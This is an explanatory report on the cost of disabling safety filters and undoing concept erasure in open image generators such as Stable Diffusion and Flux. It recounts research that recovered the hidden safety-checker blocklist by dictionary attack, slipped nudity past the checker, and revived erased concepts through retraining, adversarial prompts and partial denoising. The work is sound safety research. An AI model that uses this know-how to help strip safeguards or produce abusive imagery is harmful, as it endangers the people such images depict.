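# The cost of disabling safety filters and restoring erased concepts in open image generators

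## Where the safeguards of an open image generator sit, and how the cost of removing them is measured

An open image generator is a program that turns a written description into a picture, and whose weights (the trained numbers that determine what it draws) anyone can download, run and alter. The best-known family is Stable Diffusion, which came out in August 2022. Later examples include Flux and Qwen-Image. Developers generally try to keep such models from producing certain pictures, such as sexual or violent images, the faces of real people and imitations of living artists' styles. A company that runs its generator as an online service keeps the safeguards on its own computers, but someone who downloads an open model gets the safeguards with it and can remove them. Their effectiveness therefore depends on the cost of removing them, which varies greatly with where in the system the developer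 put them.

### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest of them took 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor (GPU). A latent diffusion model compresses each picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called its latent, and runs the diffusion process on that grid. The aim was to make training take less computation, and as a side effect retraining takes less too.

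*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes three components that generate an image in sequence. First, a text encoder converts the prompt into a set of vectors. A denoising network then starts with a latent of random noise and repeatedly estimates the noise and removes some of it, typically over a few dozen steps. The prompt's vectors enter at every step through the network's cross-attention layers, so the emerging image matches the prompt. Finally, an image decoder expands the clean latent into pixels. The denoising network does most of the computation. In the first Stable Diffusion models, it has about 860 million parameters, compared with 123 million in the text encoder.

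To train that network, the developer takes a captioned picture, compresses it to a latent, adds a known amount of noise, and has the network guess the noise. The training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

L = E ‖ ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c) ‖²

Here ε is the added noise, zₜ is the noisy latent at step t, c is the encoded caption, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of ε. The double bars and the square give the squared distance between ε̂ and ε, and E is the average over pictures, steps and draws of noise.

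This formula is the same whatever the pictures show, so the calculation that trained the model to draw a church will also train it to draw anything else for which someone has captioned pictures, including whatever the developer left out.

### Four places for a safeguard

A developer can filter unwanted pictures out of the training data before training the model. After training, the developer can change the model's weights so that it stops producing a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. Researchers call this concept erasure.

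It is also possible to leave the weights alone and steer the model while it generates. Standard software already does a form of steering. At each step the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without, and the software exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Safety methods of this type add a push away from unwanted content to the same arithmetic. The last opportunity comes after the picture is finished, when a filter can inspect it. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, a separate classifier that blacks out images it judges sexual, sits here. (Online services often filter prompts as well. For present purposes a prompt filter is like an output filter, since both sit outside the model.)

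Anyone who has the weights can change or remove steering and output filters, because both are code that surrounds the model and runs on the user's own machine. The model works well without them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards such as content filters as trivial to disable on open-weight models. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) point out that a user with enough access to the parameters can also evade steering, and say this is why later researchers turned to changing the weights.

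Users can't remove erasure or data filtering by deleting a line of code. They normally have to train the model further or search for an input that still produces the missing content. This difficulty is the main argument for filtering data. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that removing sexual images from the training data makes misuse substantially harder, because users must first train the model to produce such content. Its example is Stable Diffusion 2.x, whose developers filtered the data in this way. Less sexual content and fewer sexual model variants appeared around that version. This correlation is consistent with the paper's explanation, but users also had other reasons to prefer one version over another.

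Developers do not seem to be relying more on this safeguard over time. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) gave the same set of prompts, nine-tenths of them written to provoke unsafe pictures, to 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Newer models also follow prompts more faithfully, which could account for some of the rise.

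A user of an online image generator can usually control little beyond the prompt, unless the company sells retraining as a service, whereas someone with the weights can also control the starting noise, the surrounding code and the weights themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists what people can do with open-weight models in general: retrain them for a harmful purpose, remove protective code, or undo earlier safety training. It adds that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do so, and that the worry is the highly motivated minority.

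### What retraining changes, and by how much

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of new images. The common methods all minimise the loss given above, sometimes with an extra term, but differ in which parameters they update.

Full fine-tuning can change all of the model's weights, producing a new set as large as the original. DreamBooth is a variant for teaching a model one particular subject, such as somebody's dog. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) used three to five photographs to tie the subject to a rare word, and reported the most faithful results when they trained every layer. On Stable Diffusion, this took about five minutes on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Training so much of the model on so few pictures can make it draw every dog as that dog or repeat the poses in the photographs. To counter this, Ruiz and colleagues mixed in pictures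 of ordinary dogs that the original model had generated.

A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for language models. Where a layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W₀, with d rows and k columns, the adapted layer uses W₀ + BA. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with r very small. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and r = 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. *HyperDreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that an adapter with r = 1 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 386,000 parameters and takes up 1.6 megabytes. The weights that ordinary DreamBooth changes take up more than a gigabyte. People often combine the two methods, using DreamBooth to teach the model a subject and LoRA to store the change.

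Textual inversion leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) used the loss to search for one new word vector that makes the frozen model reproduce three to five example pictures. The user then includes the invented word in a prompt. This method can only produce what the model can already draw, and Pham and colleagues found that it works much worse for things that the training data barely contained. So if it restores a supposedly erased concept, that is decent evidence that the concept never left the weights.

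*ConceptSplit* (2025) provides a direct comparison for one subject, on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and an RTX 3090, a graphics card sold for home computers:

| Method | What the training moves | Size of the stored result | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | the model's own weights | 5.2 GB | about 7 minutes |
| EDLoRA, a LoRA variant | small added tables and a word vector | 6.6 MB | about 28 minutes |
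| Textual inversion | one word vector | 4.2 KB | about 2 hours |

Textual inversion made the smallest change but took the longest to train. This was partly because its run used far more training steps, but Gal and colleagues also needed roughly two hours per concept on two data-centre GPUs. A small file is easy to store and share, but its size is a poor guide to how long it took to produce.

### What counts as cost

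The number of images needed depends on what the model has to learn. A particular dog takes a handful of photographs because the model can already generate dogs. A whole category missing from the model takes more, and experimenters have used from a couple of hundred to a thousand. An image search supplies these for most subjects, so most of the effort is in collecting and captioning them.

Computing time is the easiest part to measure but also the easiest to misread, because the same job takes longer on a cheaper card. Reducing it can also reduce quality. *HyperDreamBooth* tested faster versions of DreamBooth that cut 1,200 training steps to 400 or 40 and made each step larger. A standard score for likeness to the subject fell from 0.441 to 0.323 with 400 steps and 0.360 with 40. The paper's own method took about 20 seconds, but it first required training a second network on 15,000 faces.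 Whoever trains such a network does most of the computing, and later users get the faster method without repeating that training.

A graphics card can do the training only if it has enough memory. Ordinary training keeps several extra numbers in memory for each weight it changes, so freezing most of the weights saves a lot. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The frozen weights still have to fit, though. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) examines three image models that range from 860 million parameters (Stable Diffusion 1.5) to 12 billion (FLUX.1-dev). At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up under 2 gigabytes in the smallest model and 24 in the largest. Memory is the only requirement on this list that has clearly increased with newer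 models.

Fine-tuning now takes less skill. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that amateurs and hobbyists can fine-tune models using programs with graphical interfaces. It is hard to say how many people still lack the skill, and the *International AI Safety Report* mentions such users without giving a number.

The last measure is the quality of the result, which determines whether the other costs are meaningful. Ten minutes of training is enough only if the model then produces the pictures the person wanted. Studies judge this with automatic classifiers or human raters, but a classifier can detect an object in a bad picture. A fair account would also include how the retraining affected the rest of the model.

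### One measure for the total

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, combine computing time and quality in a single figure. Researchers cannot lawfully or ethically generate the material in their title, so the experiments use a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The measure works for any unwanted picture. It treats the matter as a game: an attacker adapts the model (or leaves it alone), generates a picture, and wins if the picture meets the attacker's own standard. The time that takes is

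t₁ + t₂ × Q

where t₁ is the time to adapt the model, t₂ the time to generate one picture and judge it, and Q the number of tries needed to succeed at least once with a chosen probability, which they call α.

Q follows from the success rate of a single try, r. One try fails with probability 1 − r. If the tries are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Q is the smallest whole number n for which this reaches α. Solving for n gives

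Q = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r), rounded up.

As an invented example, suppose that after ten minutes of retraining one picture in five succeeds, and that each try takes five seconds. Then r = 0.2, and for a 95% chance of success the formula gives 13.4, which rounds up to 14 tries. These take 70 seconds, so the total is a little over 11 minutes, nearly all of it retraining.

If a defence lowers the success rate r to one in a thousand and everything else stays the same, Q rises to 2,995 and the total to a bit more than four hours. A computer can generate that many pictures overnight, and if a classifier judges them, nobody has to look at the failures. A low success rate is therefore a weak barrier when tries are this quick. To stretch the total to 20 years by raising Q alone, the defence would have to hold r to about one in 42 million.

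Creţu and colleagues give twenty years as an example of the limit, t_max, that a developer might demand. For a closed model, where the attacker normally cannot change the weights, t₁ is zero and the defence has to make Q enormous. For an open model, a high Q in the released version is not enough, because the attacker can spend t₁ once to get a model with a much better success rate, then make every later picture at the new, low Q. The total time can never exceed what the fastest working adaptation takes. Creţu and colleagues therefore require t₁ itself to be close to t_max, so that successful adaptation takes an effort comparable to training a model from scratch.

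Training from scratch also sets the upper limit on how much computing power a safeguard in the released weights can force an attacker to use, because anyone with that much could build an unprotected model without downloading anything. If t₁ reaches that level, the release has given the attacker no head start.

Present methods fall far short of it. The usual figure for training the first Stable Diffusion is 150,000 GPU-hours, or 17 years on a single GPU. On models with the same architecture, Creţu and colleagues measured a t₁ of 16 minutes for a LoRA adapter and 36 minutes for DreamBooth, each on one GPU. The ratio is in the hundreds of thousands, though it is rough because the processors differ.

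The formula omits memory, and t₁ as the experimenters timed it excludes the time spent collecting images, learning the software and running failed training attempts. The total is therefore too low for a beginner. It is too high for someone who downloads an adapter that another person has already trained, because t₁ is then only the download time.

The measurement also covers only one attacker using one method. Nobody can try every prompt or every way of retraining, as Creţu and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody can prove with current theory that none of them would work. A short measured time is therefore enough to show that a safeguard fails, but a long one shows only that the methods tried were slow.

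## What inspection of the released code shows about the Stable Diffusion safety checker

Anyone can work out how much effort it takes to remove the safety checker without timing an attack, because the public code shows where the checker runs and what happens without it. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) examined the code released with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The checker had almost no documentation, and the developers had hidden the list of things it blocks, so the researchers also had to recover that list.

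### How the checker decides

The checker uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. CLIP converts a picture or a piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The training brings a picture's embedding close to that of its caption, so the embedding of a beach photograph is near that of the word "beach". A programmer can therefore test pictures against a word without training a new classifier for it.

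When Stable Diffusion finishes a picture, the checker passes it through CLIP and gets an embedding of 768 numbers. It compares this with 17 stored embeddings, each of which represents a word or short phrase that the developers wanted to block. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings:

cos(v, u) = (v · u) / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

Here v is the picture's embedding, u is a stored embedding, v · u is their dot product (multiply the matching numbers and add the results), and the double bars give an embedding's length. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Every stored phrase has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. Even a picture and its own caption seldom get a high score from CLIP, so these thresholds are not as low as they look.

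Three more stored embeddings, labelled "special care" in the code, stand for depictions of children. A match with one of these does not block the picture by itself. It lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01, which makes the checker stricter. The full rule is to black out the picture if, for at least one of the 17 phrases,

cos(v, uᵢ) > τᵢ − δ

where uᵢ is the embedding of phrase i and τᵢ is its threshold. δ is 0.01 if the picture matches any special-care embedding and 0 if it matches none. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, reproduces the code, which confirms the rule. (An appendix to the paper by Rando and colleagues has the adjustment the wrong way round, though their main text is right.)

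Suppose a phrase has a threshold of 0.19 and a picture scores 0.185 against it. The checker lets the picture through unless it detects a child, in which case it lowers the threshold to 0.18 and blocks the picture. The reduction is about a twentieth of the threshold, so it affects only pictures that already scored close to the threshold.

The program replaces a blocked picture with a black rectangle and prints a message suggesting a different prompt or seed, the number that determines the starting noise.

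### Recovering the hidden list

The developers published the 17 embeddings but not the phrases behind them. They told Rando and colleagues that they withheld the phrases to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Calculating a phrase from its embedding is hard, but a guess is easy to check by running it through CLIP and comparing the result with the published embeddings. Security researchers call this a dictionary attack, and the same method is used to recover weak passwords.

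The dictionary combined the 10,000 most common English words with lists of offensive words, body parts and popular Reddit forums. Searching it took about a minute on a GPU that anyone can rent for less than a dollar. The researchers guessed some phrases of more than one word, using the closest single words as clues. They identified 15 of the 17 phrases exactly, and their best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. They also identified two of the three special-care phrases exactly.

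After the paper came out, the researchers learned that LAION, the non-profit that assembled Stable Diffusion's training data, had already posted a list of the phrases without explaining what it was for. The list confirmed the exact matches and showed that the guesses had been close.

All 17 phrases concern sex or nudity. When Rando and colleagues generated violent pictures, the checker let them through, even when the victims were children. It also let through realistic pictures of public figures in invented situations.

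### Misses and false alarms

The checker is unreliable on nudity too. CLIP produces one embedding for the whole picture, so nudity in a small part of a busy scene may not bring the embedding close enough to a blocked phrase. One of the test prompts got explicit pictures past the checker about half the time.

The safety checker also blocks harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of the 15 results. When they changed the name to Joe Biden or Penelope Cruz, or to "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. CLIP evidently represents pictures of Trump as similar to one of the blocked phrases. The checker also replaced a picture of dolphins, which Boykis was trying to make for a blog post, with a black rectangle.

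These tests used a few prompts that the researchers picked to find faults, so they give no overall error rate. The decision rule and the list of phrases are more certain because they come from the code itself. Rando and colleagues suggest improvements, such as checking each part of a picture separately, but a better classifier would help only when people run the checker.

### Why leaving it out costs nothing

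The checker runs after Stable Diffusion has generated an image and, like any output filter on a user's own machine, only if the user allows it. Leaving it out requires no training or training images, and it saves a little computing because CLIP no longer has to process each picture. In the formula given earlier (time to adapt the model, plus time per try multiplied by the number of tries), the first term is zero and the number of tries is whatever the original model needs. The hardware is the same as for running the model with the checker, which Boykis says takes 6 gigabytes of graphics memory. The user has to be able to change how a program runs, or to pick a program that never included the checker.

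The release history also shows how loosely the checker is attached to the model. Stability AI announced a version for researchers on 10 August 2022 and released the model to the public 12 days later. According to Rando and colleagues, the developers added the checker only three days before the public release, so the model ran without it for most of the research release.

Whether people got the checker depended on which software they used. According to Boykis, in 2022 people who used Diffusers, a software library from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, got the checker with it, while the model that others downloaded and ran directly had no filter. Independent programmers also wrote graphical interfaces for the model. One of the most popular, AUTOMATIC1111's web UI, appeared on the day of the public release. The developers of such an interface decide whether it runs the checker, so a user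 could be without it and never have chosen to be. Inspecting the code can show how much work it takes to remove the checker, but not how many people generated images without it or how many of them meant to.

### Evading a filter and changing a model are different problems

Leaving the checker out is different from evading a filter, which is what people try when they can't remove it. On a hosted service, the user has to find a prompt whose result gets through. If a prompt works half the time, as in the example above, five tries give a better than 95% chance of at least one success. Besides inspecting the picture, though, a hosted service can filter prompts, watch for repeated attempts, close accounts and keep its own customers from weakening the filters. NVIDIA's *black forest labs flux 1 kontext dev*, a documentation page for one of the Flux models, describes the filters on the service run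 by Black Forest Labs, the company that develops Flux. Developers who build on that service can adjust the filter for gore, but they can't adjust or remove the ones for child abuse imagery and non-consensual intimate images.

Leaving out the safety checker gives the model no new abilities. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could already produce nudity, and the checker only hid the result. Changing the model, by contrast, means altering its weights so that it can draw something it previously drew badly or not at all. If the developer has erased a concept or filtered the training data, switching off a filter reveals little.

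Removing the checker costs nothing, however well or badly it classifies images, so a high success rate for evasive prompts is not evidence about the cost of removal. Nor is free removal of the checker evidence that retraining is cheap.

### The case for shipping a removable filter

Many people don't want to remove the checker. A model trained on pictures from the web can produce unrequested nudity, and a filter spares users who would rather not see it. Rando and colleagues mention that Stable Diffusion's early users included children. For this purpose, it hardly matters that a determined person can switch the filter off. False alarms matter more, because someone who asks for dolphins and keeps getting black rectangles has an innocent reason to switch it off.

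Including a filter in the standard software also gives application builders a default. If a small company builds a drawing website with Diffusers and leaves the checker in place, visitors can't disable it because they can't reach the code, just as with any other hosted service. The company gets this protection without building its own classifier.

Rando and colleagues objected that, because the list of phrases was secret and the documentation poor, people building applications had no easy way to learn that the checker ignored violence and might not have added anything to cover it. They judged the checker probably unsuitable for applications with high safety standards. They accepted that hiding the phrases spared users some explicit content, but thought the drawbacks were greater. They recommended documenting the filter and publishing its known weaknesses, and thought that removing sexual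 pictures from the training data would probably prevent far more misuse than any output filter. These are reasons not to rely on a filter that outsiders cannot assess, rather than reasons to leave filters out.

A supplied filter can also help users meet a legal duty, since some licences now require filtering.

### Filters and licences in late 2026

Flux gives the clearest view of current practice because its developer, Black Forest Labs, publishes detailed model cards and licences. *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the card for a 4-billion-parameter model, says that the download repository for the klein models includes filters for sexual content and for protected content such as other people's intellectual property. The filters cover inputs as well as outputs, which matters because these models also edit pictures that users supply. *FLUX.2 dev*, the card for a larger model, lists similar filters.

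A filter included in the repository doesn't necessarily run automatically. The sample code on the klein card, which uses Diffusers, loads the model, generates an image and saves it, with no visible filtering step. The card also encourages deployers to "implement" the filters. Both suggest that users have to add filtering themselves, at least when they run the model through Diffusers. If so, the default is weaker than it was in 2022, when people who used Stable Diffusion through Diffusers got the checker unless they removed it.

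The licence determines whether filters are required, and it differs within the klein model family. The 9-billion-parameter models have a non-commercial licence that requires either filters or manual review. The 4-billion-parameter models have Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and Black Forest Labs only encourages filtering for them. The smaller model's card lists forbidden uses, including non-consensual intimate imagery, but states that nothing in the card restricts or modifies the licence. The list therefore seems to have no contractual force, although the law on such images still applies.

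Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* has the stricter terms. Users must either maintain filters against unlawful or infringing content or make sure that someone reviews the output before it is shown or passed on. Using the supplied filters is optional. A separate clause forbids removing any protection the company uses in connection with the model or enabling functions disabled in the model. Someone who replaces the supplied filter with another appears to comply with the first clause, but it is unclear whether they breach the second. Retraining the model to draw what its developer suppressed looks like a much clearer breach.

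Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* and *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* also require content filtering from businesses that pay to run the dev models on their own machines.

Earlier licences for open image models focused on how people used the model. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, which Stability AI used for later versions of Stable Diffusion, lets people release modified versions under other terms as long as they keep at least the original use restrictions. A requirement to run a filter goes further, because a user can breach it without making a forbidden picture.

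These duties make removing a filter legally riskier, but removal still takes no technical effort. A breach ends the non-commercial licence automatically, and users must cover Black Forest Labs' losses from claims that arise because they failed to filter. This gives a business good reason to keep a filter running, but it matters much less to someone at home who already intends to break the law. On the official download page for the dev model, *FLUX.2-dev*, the company asks people to share contact information and accept the licence first, which removes some anonymity but doesn't let it see what they generate. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs acknowledges that people can run open models without appropriate safeguards, sometimes on consumer hardware, and that it can't fully withdraw a model after release. The company sends takedown requests to websites and services that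 misuse its models, so it can act more easily against public misuse than private misuse.

The newest Flux release needs even less hardware. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), which announced the 5.6-billion-parameter model in October, says that a compressed version runs on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. The model has a new licence, the FLUX Kommunity License, but the announcement doesn't set out its terms. According to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026), the company filtered the training data, gave the model targeted safety training and hired an outside firm to test it. The article adds that developers remain responsible for how they deploy the model.

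Other developers' licences often restrict commercial use. Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1 in September under a research licence and licenses commercial use separately, as gen-ai.news reported in *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1 claims to beat closed models in image generation* (2026). NVIDIA restricted its Nemotron-Labs-Image model, released on 25 November, to non-commercial research and evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026). NVIDIA's reference setup for that model uses four data-centre GPUs, so few people could run it at home in that form. The Chinese company MiniMax released the weights of its H3-Image model the same month, as TechNode reported in *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images* (2026). Limits on commercial use have little effect on what hobbyists generate in private.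 A filtering requirement in one model's licence binds only the people who choose that model, and many others are available.

Companies that host open models may also leave filtering to the user. In *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, its documentation for the small klein model, NVIDIA advises users to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls, and points them to a separate NVIDIA model for the purpose.

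Black Forest Labs now puts much of its safety effort into the model weights. For FLUX.2, it filtered the training data and then fine-tuned the models several times to suppress certain concepts. It hired a testing firm, Cinder, to try to elicit child abuse imagery and non-consensual intimate images with about 3,800 prompts, some accompanied by uploaded pictures, and human reviewers classified the results. Black Forest Labs reports that the fine-tuning cut successful attempts by 77 to 98%, and that the released models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open models. Further tests suggested that standard moderation during deployment would stop nearly all of the remaining failures, provided the deployer keeps it on. All of these tests used the weights as released. The company expects that retraining its models to undo the safeguards will take more expertise, data and computing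 than retraining other models, but the evaluation could not measure that directly.

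## What concept erasure changes in a model, and why theory predicts it can be undone

Researchers proposed concept erasure in 2023 as a safeguard that users could not leave out, unlike the safety checker, and that cost far less than retraining the model on filtered pictures. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) removed a concept from a trained model using only the concept's name. They wrote in the abstract that the erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but elsewhere in the paper they wrote only that such users can't easily circumvent it. They tested what the erased models drew from prompts, but did not try to retrain the models.

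Erasure can only protect a model if the developer does it before release. Most of the experiments below use Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose original weights anyone can still download, so they simulate the situation of a developer who keeps the unerased version private.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

The method of Gandikota and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from a description of the model they would like to end up with:

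P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here x is a picture, c is the concept to erase, P_old(x) is the probability that the original model produces x, and P_old(c | x) is the probability it assigns to x showing the concept. The number η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two pictures, and assigns one a 90% probability of being a Van Gogh and the other 10%. With η = 1, the new model should produce the second picture nine times as often as the first. With η = 3, the ratio is 729. The first picture becomes rare, but its probability never reaches zero.

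A diffusion model doesn't store these probabilities, so the formula has to become a statement about noise. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and Bayes' rule replaces P_old(c | x) with the ratio of P_old(x | c) to P_old(x), apart from a constant. The network's noise estimate is proportional to the gradient of the log-probability (with the sign reversed), which gives a target for training:

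target = ε\*(zₜ, t) − η [ε\*(zₜ, t, c) − ε\*(zₜ, t)]

ε\* is the noise estimate of the original network, which stays frozen. The first term is its estimate without a prompt. The bracket is the difference that the prompt makes, which is the network's own account of what the concept adds to the picture. Ordinary image generation exaggerates this difference, whereas ESD subtracts it.

In an invented example, the original network estimates 0.5 for one element of the latent without a prompt and 0.7 with the prompt "Van Gogh". With η = 1, the new network is trained to output 0.3 for "Van Gogh". If the software then multiplies the prompt's effect by 7.5, as is common, the original model gets 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 2.0, while the erased one gets 0.5 − 7.5 × 0.2 = −1.0, so the prompt now moves the picture away from Van Gogh.

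At each training step, the network being trained partly generates a picture from the concept's name, and the frozen copy estimates the noise in that picture with and without the name. Training then moves the network toward the target computed from these two estimates. This requires no collected pictures, because the original model can already generate the concept. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 such steps.

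ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the denoising network. It suits erasing an artist's style because it takes effect mainly when the prompt names the artist. ESD-u trains the network's other layers, which affect how a concept is drawn whether or not the prompt mentions it. Gandikota and colleagues therefore used ESD-u for nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

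On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 134 after erasure with ESD-u. Raising the erasure strength, η, from 1 to 10 removed 92% of nudity instead of 83%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%. Some objects were also hard to erase. After Gandikota and colleagues erased "church", a classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the pictures, compared with 74% before. Some pictures had lost the crosses but still showed the building.

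The formula for P_new covers everything the model might produce, but training directly sets the network's output only when the prompt names the concept. Training changes the output for other prompts, or for unusual starting noise, only because the same weights process them.

### Editing cross-attention directly

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a method that requires no training. The only weights UCE changes are two tables in each cross-attention layer. One table turns each of the prompt's vectors into a "key", which determines which parts of the picture the corresponding word affects. The other turns the vector into a "value", which determines what the word contributes there.

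For each table, UCE looks for new weights W that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ\*‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase. It penalises any difference between the key and value the new table gives each concept, cᵢ, and those the old table gave a harmless substitute, cᵢ\*. An artist's name might get the key and value of "art", and "nudity" might get those of an empty prompt. The second sum runs over the concepts to keep, and penalises any change in their keys and values. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the best W directly. The edit takes less than a minute.

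UCE could erase about 100 artists before image quality dropped noticeably. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the original model scored 14.5, compared with 15.1 after 100 erasures and 72.4 after 500. Kim and Qi list a later method of this type, EMCID, that makes more than 1,000 edits at once.

UCE breaks the link between a word and a picture. It doesn't change the layers that draw the picture from keys and values, so another input may still produce keys and values close enough to the old ones to draw the erased concept. Pham and colleagues had considerable success finding such inputs by learning new word vectors for erased concepts.

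### Adapters, erasers and adversarial training

Erasing a word can leave traces of its meaning in the neighbouring words, because the text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) still generated a puppy after replacing the vector for "puppy" with the one that marks the end of the prompt. Their method therefore begins with a direct edit that makes the model treat the surrounding words as if the prompt had named something generic. It then trains a LoRA adapter for each concept, which weakens the network's attention to the concept's name in the parts of the picture where the concept would appear. This training concentrates on the later stages of denoising, when a vague face becomes a particular person, so that erasing one person named Paul does less harm to images of others with the same name. A second direct calculation merges the adapters.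 Like UCE, MACE changes only the key and value tables.

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) leaves all the original weights unchanged. It adds a small module, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer and trains only these erasers, which amount to 0.37% of the denoising network's parameters. It uses ESD's training target and adds a penalty for changing parts of the picture where the concept is absent. Training also alternates between finding a prompt vector that brings the concept back and training the erasers to resist it.

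Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the same contest in their method, AdvUnlearn, described in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. An inner step searches for a small addition to the prompt that revives the concept, and an outer step changes the weights so that the altered prompt no longer works. An extra term keeps the model's outputs for 243 harmless prompts close to the original ones, because without it this kind of training badly damaged ordinary pictures.

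Zhang and colleagues applied AdvUnlearn to different parts of the model and measured how often an automatic search for adversarial prompts recovered nudity. The search succeeded on 73% of the test prompts against ordinary ESD, 65% against AdvUnlearn applied to the denoising network, and 21% against AdvUnlearn applied to the text encoder. They chose the text encoder, which leaves the denoising network unchanged. An attack that learned a vector instead of choosing words still succeeded 39% of the time. At the reported 79 seconds per iteration, AdvUnlearn's 1,000 iterations take nearly 22 hours on one workstation GPU, compared with under a minute for UCE.

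AdvUnlearn's new text encoder has the advantage of working in other models too. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it cut the search's success rate from 96% to 16% without more training. For an open-weight model, this portability is also a weakness, because the original text encoder is public and the denoising network can still draw whatever it could before. The protection lasts only as long as the user keeps the new encoder. Receler has the same weakness because its erasers are also separate parts. Both methods make a model much harder to defeat with prompts, which matters for a hosted service, but they give up some of the advantage that erasure was supposed to have over a filter.

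Researchers are still developing methods that erase concepts in the text encoder. *TEA* (2026) trains the encoder until classifiers can't distinguish its outputs for prompts that evoke the concept from its outputs for other prompts. Its mathematical bound limits the risk of the concept appearing on the first kind of prompt to the risk on the second kind plus a term for how distinguishable the two are. The bound applies to prompts that go through the retrained encoder, and the training leaves the image generator unchanged.

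### Two accounts of what erasure achieves

When an erased model draws a landscape for the prompt "a dog", it may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or the word may only have stopped working. The second explanation is plausible because a diffusion model draws something coherent even when the prompt is a random string of letters. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes both possibilities. In "guidance-based avoidance", the prompt no longer leads to the concept, but the model could still draw it if guided to it another way. In "destruction-based removal", the model has become unlikely to produce the concept however it is guided.

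The study tested erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. Besides UCE and ESD, the methods included gradient ascent, which trains the model to be worse at generating the concept, and the task-vector method, which trains a copy of the model to be better at generating it and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Another method, STEREO, searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains the model against them.

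In one test, the original model carried out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model finished the picture. Another test added extra noise after every step, so that the process explored a wider range of possible pictures, and kept the best of several results. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the percentage in which it recognised concepts the model was supposed to keep.

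| Method | Plain prompt | After 5 original steps | After 10 original steps | With extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

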